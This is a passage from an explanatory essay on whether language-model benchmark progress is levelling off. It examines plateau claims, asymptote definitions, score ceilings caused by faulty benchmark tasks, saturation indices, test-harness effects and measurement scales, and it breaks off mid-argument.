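# Is benchmark progress in language models asymptotic? What the claim means and what would have to be measured

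## What it means to call progress asymptotic

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Further rounds of training produce a model that answers questions and follows instructions, such as ChatGPT. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this training takes. AI companies have increased it enormously since about 2019, a strategy called scaling. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, in the later rounds of training, to write out many intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it use more computation on harder questions. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was an early example.

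Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, covers 57 subjects, including history, mathematics and computer science. When someone plots the best scores against the models' release dates, the curve often climbs steeply and then flattens. People describe this flattening by saying that progress has hit a wall, that returns are diminishing, that capability is plateauing, or that the curve is approaching an asymptote.

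The last description is the strongest, and it has an exact mathematical meaning. It implies that language models will draw ever closer to a particular level and never pass it. The claim can be true or false only once someone has specified which quantity levels off, as a function of what, and at what value. Most public versions of the claim leave out at least one of these.

### The claim in its users' words

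In *What Happens When AI Performance Asymptotes?*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2024) wrote that model performance "will soon asymptote - at least on this metric", referring to MMLU. He gave the scores of four OpenAI models. The last column of the table below adds the pace of improvement, calculated from his dates.

| Model | Release | Parameters (billions) | MMLU score | Points gained per year since previous model |
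| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 | 32.4% | – |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 175 | 53.9% | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 175 | 70.0% | 9 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1,760 | 86.4% | 16 |

These four points do not flatten, since the last step was as fast as the first. Tunguz's worry came from a second chart, which showed models of many sizes and from many companies converging. His interest was commercial (why pay for a model if a free one works as well?). His remark was a safe forecast about MMLU because GPT-4 had left only 13.6 points to gain, so no later model, however good, could repeat the 32.5-point rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Because this follows from scores being capped at 100%, the remark is an example of the asymptote claim, not evidence for it.

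A month later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a fuller case in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He was answering Ethan Mollick, who had written that the capabilities of language models double every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind this figure measured how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was falling, not how fast capabilities were growing. He then plotted MMLU scores and found huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but very little improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, a model 13 months newer. He acknowledged that scores have little room to spread near the top of a scale, a problem statisticians call restriction of range, and that the practical ceiling on MMLU might be 95%. His "gut sense" was that models had not reached it yet.

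So Marcus looked for a measure with more room for improvement and chose Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts words into groups. Lech Mazur had tested a range of models on 267 of these puzzles. In Mazur's first results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0. Marcus guessed that bright humans would get 90% or more. On his chart, most of the rise came with the original GPT-4, and the Turbo versions added only a modest amount.

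This is a much better argument than the one from MMLU, because 69 points were still open and later scores on the same puzzles could have counted against him. Its weakness is that the flat part of the curve is one step in one company's line of models. A commenter on Marcus's post objected that OpenAI had probably built GPT-4 Turbo as a fast version of GPT-4. If so, a small gain was no surprise and the interval contained no new generation. When Marcus restated the conclusion in *CONFIRMED* in November 2024, he could cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that more chips were no longer bringing the same improvements, and the journalist Amir Efrati, who had written that OpenAI's next model, Orion, showed progress slowing. Marcus repeated the conclusion in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann.

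At least one measure with no maximum score kept rising after GPT-4, the model at which Marcus's curves bent. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives METR's values as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 27-fold.

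GPT-5 nevertheless set off the next round of plateau claims. Cal Newport's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in *The New Yorker* that month, argued that the original scaling strategy had stopped producing large gains after GPT-4. Orion had improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and companies had turned to post-training, the refinement of a model that has already learned from its main body of text. Newport did not deny that scores had gone up. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 with more than two dozen charts, and he accepted that the model was better at programming. But the gains felt narrow to him, like those of a software update, and he quoted Marcus's remark that few companies were calling their 2025 models a lot more useful than those of 2024. In this argument, something like breadth or usefulness has levelled off, but neither Newport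 nor Marcus had measurements of it over time.

Progress appeared to continue after that. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 models restored some of the industry's confidence in November 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single estimate of capability from many benchmarks, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scores about 141, and GPT-5.4 mini, released seven months later, scores about 149. Part of that gap may reflect size, since mini models are larger than nano models. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) states the opposite claim outright: "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating".

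The newest version of the plateau claim comes from the same institute. Stanford HAI is home to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts every five years where the field stands. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered the panel's November 2026 findings under a headline about scaling "running out of road". According to the panel, new high-quality data is running short, and the compute for frontier models (those among the most capable at their release) costs too much. The list of takeaways reproduced in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is more careful than the headline. According to the list, scaling is running into constraints on data and compute, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and towards the compute that models use while answering. The last takeaway is that, at the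 current pace, the next five years are expected to surprise people as much as the last five did. The panel's claim is about the inputs to one method and doesn't specify a level at which any output stops, so both Stanford documents could be right.

### Limits, and things that look like limits

A function f(x) has a horizontal asymptote at the value L if, for every tolerance ε greater than zero, there is a point x₀ after which f(x) stays within ε of L. However small ε is, the curve must eventually come within that distance of L and remain within it, so coming fairly close to L or staying near it for a while is not enough.

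The function 1 − 1/x meets the condition with L = 1. It stays within 0.01 of 1 once x is past 100, within 0.001 once x is past 1,000, and within any smaller positive margin once x is large enough. The base-10 logarithm of x also gets flatter as x increases.

| x | 1 − 1/x | log₁₀ x |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 4 |

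On ordinary graph paper, 1 − 1/x and log₁₀ x both end up looking level. Between x = 9,000 and x = 10,000 the logarithm rises by less than 0.05. Yet it has no limit, since for any proposed limit L, it reaches L + 1 at x = 10^(L+1) and keeps rising. The curves differ in how fast their gains shrink. The slope of 1 − 1/x falls off as 1/x², and gains of that size add up to a finite total however long they continue. The slope of the logarithm falls off only as 1/x, so its gains eventually add up to more than any bound, even though they keep shrinking.

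Diminishing returns means that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. A steadily rising curve that approaches a limit must eventually show diminishing returns, but a curve can also show them without having a limit, as the logarithm does. The distinction matters for the history above because the people scaling the models always knew that returns were diminishing. Newport describes the curve in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling as a "hockey stick", which suggests growing returns. The paper's power laws show the opposite. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the prediction error by the same fraction, so each further improvement takes about ten times as much compute as the last. In a comment under Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* (2024), the essayist Gwern noted that researchers had known and measured these severe diminishing returns all along, and had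 used them to forecast and design the models. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Gwern therefore wants the phrase to mean results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. One could check for such a shortfall, but finding it would not establish a limit.

An inflection point is where a curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. In discussions of AI, it often appears with the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts out almost exponentially and levels off at a fixed value. The formula is f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the limit, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the inflection point. A logistic curve reaches half of L at its inflection point, so doubling its value there gives the asymptote. Other curves can have an inflection point without having an asymptote. For example, log(1 + x²) steepens from x = 0 to x = 1, then flattens but grows without bound.

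Fitting a logistic curve to data assumes a limit in advance, because the formula includes one. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and dates the inflection point to 6 June 2025, while granting that it is not clear progress will plateau. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released after the analysis did not follow its forecast.

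A pause is a flat stretch with more growth after it. Astral Codex Ten's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better technology replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the ramjet, because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build anything faster. Someone looking only at the record could easily mistake any of these flat stretches for a limit of flight. Talk of a "wall" in AI also usually seems to mean a pause. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Landymore quotes, described the possibility as an unforeseen difficulty for which "we don't find any solution quickly", and he thought it the less likely outcome.

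Astral Codex Ten also discusses the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (another word for S-curves), and accepts it as true. Nothing physical grows forever. But a limit at some unknown level is compatible with nearly any forecast. Someone worried that AI will reach a particular level of capability needs to know whether the curve bends below that level or far above it. The slogan doesn't specify which, and neither does an asymptote claim without a value for L.

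A curve can also have a vertical asymptote, which means that it grows past every bound as it approaches a finite date. If a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x², and starts at 1 at time 0, then x = 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value at t = 1. In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to x itself, and x is finite on every date. Vertical asymptotes come up in the debate over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research that their capabilities "take off" towards a technological singularity. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, takes the sceptic's side. A takeoff could be dramatic without a vertical asymptote, since fast exponential growth would be enough. From here on, "asymptote" means the horizontal kind.

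### What goes on the horizontal axis

Most plateau claims plot scores against release dates, which is an odd choice because models improve when people put in more compute, more data and better methods. The shape of the curve over time therefore depends on how fast those inputs grow.

Suppose that a score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C, so that S = a + b·log₁₀ C. Returns to compute then diminish severely, as every b points cost ten times as much compute as the b points before. Suppose further that compute grows exponentially, multiplying by g each year from a starting value C₀. After t years C = C₀·gᵗ, and therefore

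S = a + b·log₁₀ C₀ + (b·log₁₀ g)·t.

This is a straight line in time, because the exponential growth of the input exactly offsets the logarithm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1 Research Development* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Global capacity is not the same as the compute used to train any single model, but if training compute grew at that rate, a benchmark score that rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute would rise 5.2 points every year.

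If compute stops growing, the score goes flat that same year, which would look like an abrupt plateau on a chart against time. The technology and the relation between S and C are unchanged, and the next tenfold increase in compute would still add 10 points. The score flattens more gradually if compute grows by equal amounts instead of equal multiples. If compute goes from 1 unit to 2, then 3, then 4, the score gains 3 points in the first year and less than half a point in the ninth. A reader commenting on Marcus's post suspected that this was already happening in 2024. The reader reasoned that if accuracy rises linearly only when data grows exponentially, and data and compute were growing linearly, the result would be "nearly a plateau".

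The constraints the AI100 panel reports, scarce data and unaffordable compute, would produce this kind of plateau. The cause matters a lot for the claim that language models themselves are approaching a limit, because a plateau caused by budgets would end when budgets grew or chips got cheaper. It may hardly matter to someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do in 2030.

The same data can show progress slowing when measured by model generation and accelerating when measured by calendar time. METR's time horizons, as Obsolete lists them, rose about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is a slowdown per generation. But the first gap lasted 34 months and the second 29, so the doubling time fell from 6.7 months to 6.1, a slight acceleration.

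Measuring progress against compute instead of time is an improvement, but it still leaves out some of what raises scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the high end of the benchmark scores that models reach at each pre-training budget, fitting a sigmoid that levels off against the logarithm of compute. The paper also examines how stable this relation is as the field evolves, and there is reason to question its stability. In Tunguz's table, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by 16 points. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Reasoning models also spend computation on each answer, which pre-training compute doesn't include.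 The strongest version of Newport's argument is that the curve has flattened against pre-training alone. That could well be true even if scores keep rising with everything developers do taken together.

### Conditions for a meaningful claim

Five conditions seem necessary to assess a claim that progress is asymptotic. They are inferences from the definitions and cases above, not an established standard.

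1. The quantity needs a definition that does not depend on the curve. "Capability" on its own will not do. A reader of Marcus's post asked what a doubling of capabilities would even be: twice the score on some test, twice as many things done in a given time, or half the power for the same task? Each of these could level off while the others kept rising. The condition applies just as much to people who say that capability is accelerating.

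2. The claim has to state its horizontal variable. Levelling off against time, against training compute and against total spending are different events with different causes, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

3. It also has to say which systems it covers. Ramjets have a top speed, and it is a poor guide to the top speed of aircraft. Marcus himself appears to hold a restricted version of the claim, since he told Newport that new techniques could still bring human-level AI as early as the 2030s. A limit on models that improve through pre-training alone would leave reasoning models untouched, and a limit on language models would leave room for whatever replaces them.

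4. The measuring instrument must not be what creates the limit. MMLU scores will level off at or below 100% if language models go on improving for a century, and they will do the same if all work on them stops tomorrow. A benchmark in that state, on which the best models can no longer be told apart, has reached saturation. Marcus's switch from MMLU to Connections was an attempt to meet this condition, and for the models of 2024 it succeeded.

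5. There has to be evidence that the gap to the limit is closing. Shrinking gains are not enough, because the logarithm has those too. What would count is an estimate of L, preferably from some source other than the curve, together with measurements whose distance from L keeps falling towards zero. Epidemics show what this looks like when it works: the size of the susceptible population puts a bound on the number of cases long before the curve bends. For language models the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, heads his discussion of the matter "Clear limits don't exist". He thinks it entirely possible that the current approach keeps working, and also possible that something breaks.

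## Ceilings built into percentage scores

It is hard to find a measuring instrument that doesn't create a limit of its own. On a percentage scale, the record, meaning the best score so far on a benchmark, always has a limit, whatever models are tested. The record never falls and cannot pass 100%, so there is a lowest value, L, that it never exceeds. For any positive tolerance ε, the record must at some point rise above L − ε, since otherwise L would not be the lowest such value. From then on it stays between L − ε and L. Because this holds for every ε, the record has a horizontal asymptote at L.

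The proof doesn't depend on any facts about language models, so it holds whether or not they are still improving. On a test of n questions worth one mark each, the record can improve at most n times, so it must eventually stop changing. Scores on every benchmark therefore have an asymptote. The value of L and the reason for it could still be informative.

### Wrong keys and broken graders

A percentage score can't exceed 100%, but many tests have a lower ceiling in practice because answer keys contain mistakes and automatic graders reject correct answers. If a share e of the questions has such a defect, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 1 − e. Researchers who don't know e sometimes use the highest score so far as the ceiling, but that score only shows that the true ceiling is at least that high.

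SWE-bench, a test of software repair, shows how far below 100% the error ceiling can be. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record rose quickly at first, then slowed, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts.

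The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a diagram tool, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed at once. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the description covered. One task description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.

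Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was 2.7 points below the error ceiling. The last six months look like a slowdown with plenty of room left if scores are measured against 100%, but in that time models closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to 83.6%. The true error ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

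It could also be higher, because models sometimes pass faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise. In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, along with the correct version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. This is contamination, meaning test material was in the training data.

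OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The record on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final judgment, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

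Models can pass some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken. Otherwise none could have scored above roughly 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from those tasks. Some have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass, but this was the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers', too few to account for ten points. Models must therefore also be passing some tasks with overly strict tests or missing requirements, whether by good guesses or from memory. Because defects can raise scores as well as lower them, subtracting the error rate from 100% does not give the ceiling of SWE-bench Pro.

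### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divides what is usually called saturation into two cases. In both, the scores of the leading models are statistically indistinguishable. The benchmark is saturated if those scores are also close to its ceiling, and stagnant if they are not. A benchmark may stagnate because the models share a weakness or because the test is too noisy to separate them, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

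To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores, s₁ to s₅, written as fractions, on a test of n questions. They first estimate the standard error of each score, which is the amount by which it would typically vary by chance with a different sample of questions:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

The textbook formula has n where this one has √n. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the textbook formula the biggest would have almost no estimated error and would hardly ever count as saturated. The gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of that gap, is the normalised range R, and the saturation index follows from R:

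SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index reaches 0.7 and very high when it reaches 0.9.

MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has top scores of 99.2%, 99.0%, 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, which gives

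SE_Δ = √( (0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4 ) ≈ 0.0338

R = 0.0100 / 0.0338 ≈ 0.296

index = exp(−0.296²) ≈ 0.92

With the textbook n, the same scores give R ≈ 1.40 and an index of 0.14, and MATH-500 drops from the highest of the study's five bands to the second lowest. Across the whole set, Akhtar and colleagues found that the two formulas ranked benchmarks similarly (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. Most of those that moved went to a neighbouring band. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

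The index also has no separate term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use s₁, the best observed score, as a stand-in, which places the best model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only about 79%. For a given spread of scores, the index is highest near 50%, where s(1 − s) is largest. Five models spread between 49% and 50% on a 500-question test would get an index of 0.996, higher than that of MATH-500, where scores are near 99%.

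The index therefore can't show whether scores have reached the test's ceiling or models have stopped improving. Akhtar and colleagues interpret LiveBench as a case of stagnation, but that interpretation depends on the 79% score and on the error ceiling being well above it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the index to seven writing benchmarks and uses it together with the best score, which at least shows how much of the scale is left.

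### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from the reports of large AI developers. Twenty-nine had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The researchers also examined 14 properties that might be related to saturation and tested six common beliefs about what causes it.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Finding |
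| --- | --- | --- |
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | A raw difference, which age largely explains |
| Human-written tests hold out longer than synthetic ones | Several categories | Some support for tests written by experts; synthetic tests are too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
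| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | A modest trend with age; no significant effect of citations after controlling for age |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 and 46 | No significant difference |

The result for private tests is the most prominent in the paper's summary, but it rests on four benchmarks, which is too few to show that keeping tests private doesn't help. The effect of age is also weaker than one might expect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. That difference is not statistically significant, but age is one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that considers all the properties together.

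Size is the other consistent factor, and larger tests are less saturated. Part of this result follows from the index's formula, which depends on the number of questions. If MATH-500 had 50,000 questions and the same five scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.42. Larger tests do separate close competitors better, so the advice to build them is sound, but the result doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

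### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

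The corrections complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 a grader was found to be rejecting correct answers to one problem, which five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch released the corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public. Astra's 97.6% is therefore 40 of the 41 private problems.

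Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. But the corrections cannot account for most of the rise. Even if none of the 18 problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved were among the seven that Epoch removed, and the model would also have solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have had 30 of 41 (73%), ten fewer than Astra. Prior access is another possible explanation, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and holds the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48. However, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 that Epoch had withheld (55%) than on those 28 (25%). A similar comparison for Astra would help test this explanation.

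Tier 4 saturated because models improved quickly, going from solving almost none of it to almost all of it in 14 months. A chart of the coming year will look nearly flat however much models improve, because the score can rise by only 2.4 more points.

The same model scores much lower on a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The highest achievable score is unknown because nobody has a full set of answers.

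An earlier attempt by Epoch AI to estimate a ceiling shows how easily defects can be mistaken for a limit of the models. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the easier Tiers 1 to 3. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once across all 32, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Pooling these runs with those of other models raised the share solved at least once to 57%. Epoch guessed that the models of the time would not pass 70% however many times they were run.

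Epoch divided the remaining 30% of problems into 10% that might be faulty and 20% that were probably beyond those models. The allowance for faults was far too small, because 42% of FrontierMath's problems contained errors. Some errors don't prevent a correct answer, and the models may have solved some of the faulty problems, but many of the problems that seemed too hard for them could have been impossible for anyone to get right.

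### The same model under two test setups

A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and manages what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline. On the foundation's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

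OpenAI suspected that its models were capable of more than their ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

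According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings open to every customer were fair but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. He was willing to accept different settings for different companies, which could make comparisons less equal, as long as everyone reported the settings and the cost.

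The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, whereas the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
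| --- | ---: | ---: |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day. Press coverage widely compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. On the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

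With the Provider Adapter, the scores are so close to 100% that extra effort can barely raise them. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% and on average used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, a margin that the score does not reflect.

The Standard column is more deceptive, because its scores appear to level off even though the same model scored 98.0% at low effort once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Leaving aside the odd result for no reasoning, each step up in effort adds less than the last: 21.1 points, then 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes curves of score against thinking time as typically showing "asymptotic behavior", and anyone extrapolating this one would probably put the limit somewhere in the 60s.

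## Why the shape of a curve depends on the unit

Anyone who extrapolates those shrinking gains assumes that a percentage point represents as much ability at 60% as at 20%. Nearly every claim that a benchmark curve is slowing, accelerating or past its inflection point depends on the same assumption. It may be false, because equal shares of a test need not measure equal amounts of ability.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

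In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing what they express. Three of his types matter here.

| Scale | What has meaning | Permitted changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in °C or °F |
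| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, weight, temperature in kelvins |

On a scale of mineral hardness, harder minerals get higher numbers. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well, such as the squares of the original ones. A change that keeps the order of all values but may stretch or compress the gaps between them is called a monotone transformation.

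Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps equal steps equal but changes ratios. Warming from 10 °C to 20 °C and then to 30 °C means going from 50 °F to 68 °F and then to 86 °F, so the two steps are equal on both scales. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, where zero means none of the quantity. On the Kelvin scale, which has one, the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is a rise of only 3.5%. Running speed also has a true zero, so someone who runs 100 metres in 10 seconds is twice as fast as someone who takes 20, in either metres per second or miles per hour.

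A statement is meaningful on a given scale if it stays true under every change the scale permits. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives this as Stevens's principle for choosing statistics, which is to use only those that do not depend on which legitimate version of the scale one has. Stevens adds that a scale is not even an interval scale if it would serve its purpose just as well with all its values squared or cubed. By this test a leaderboard is not an interval scale, because squaring every score does not change the ranking.

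Test scores are hard to classify because they belong to two types of scale. A count of correct answers is on a ratio scale, so 60 correct answers are twice as many as 30, but the same score is at best ordinal as a measure of mathematical ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table by Stevens that lists counts under ratio scales and raw scores under ordinal scales.

Two scales with a true zero can still give the same history different shapes. A runner whose time for 100 metres falls from 20 seconds to 15 and then to 10 improves by five seconds each time. The runner's speeds are 5, 6.7 and 10 metres per second, so in speed the second gain is twice the first. Whether the runner's progress was steady or accelerating depends on whether we want to know about time or speed.

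### One series of scores in three units

Suppose that five models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on a test. If p is the share of right answers, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. (The last two columns use the unrounded scores of 73.1%, 88.1%, 95.3% and 98.2%.)

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Odds |
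| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 50% | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 73% | 23 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 15 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 95% | 7 | 3 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 98% | 3 | 4 | 54.6 |

Progress has almost stopped when measured in percentage points, but it is linear in log-odds and exponential in odds. The last step in odds is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

Each of these units can be the right one, depending on how the model is used. Someone who pays for each right answer cares about the percentage, which the last model barely improves. But if a person has to step in whenever the model fails, the number of right answers per wrong one matters more, and the last model is a big improvement because it raises that number from 20 to 55.

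A fourth unit, the success rate on jobs made up of three such questions, gives the curve an inflection point that it did not have before. If a job succeeds only when all three answers are right, and failures are independent, its chance of success is p³. The series becomes 12.5%, 39.1%, 68.3%, 86.4% and 94.7%, with gains of 27, 29, 18 and 8 points, so the curve steepens before it flattens.

In real scores too, which gain is largest depends on the unit. In Tunguz's MMLU figures, the largest gain in percentage points is from GPT-2 to GPT-3, at 21.5 points. In log-odds, the largest is from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, at 1.00, compared with 0.89 from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

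Log-odds do not straighten every curve. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's successive gains from low to maximum effort are 1.09, 0.66, 0.18 and 0.14 in log-odds, so its curve flattens in that unit too. But every rising series has a monotone transformation that straightens it, because one can always renumber its values 1, 2, 3 and so on.

### From flat scores to flat capability

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2026) and *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) use this point against most claims about the pace of AI. Their argument goes roughly as follows.

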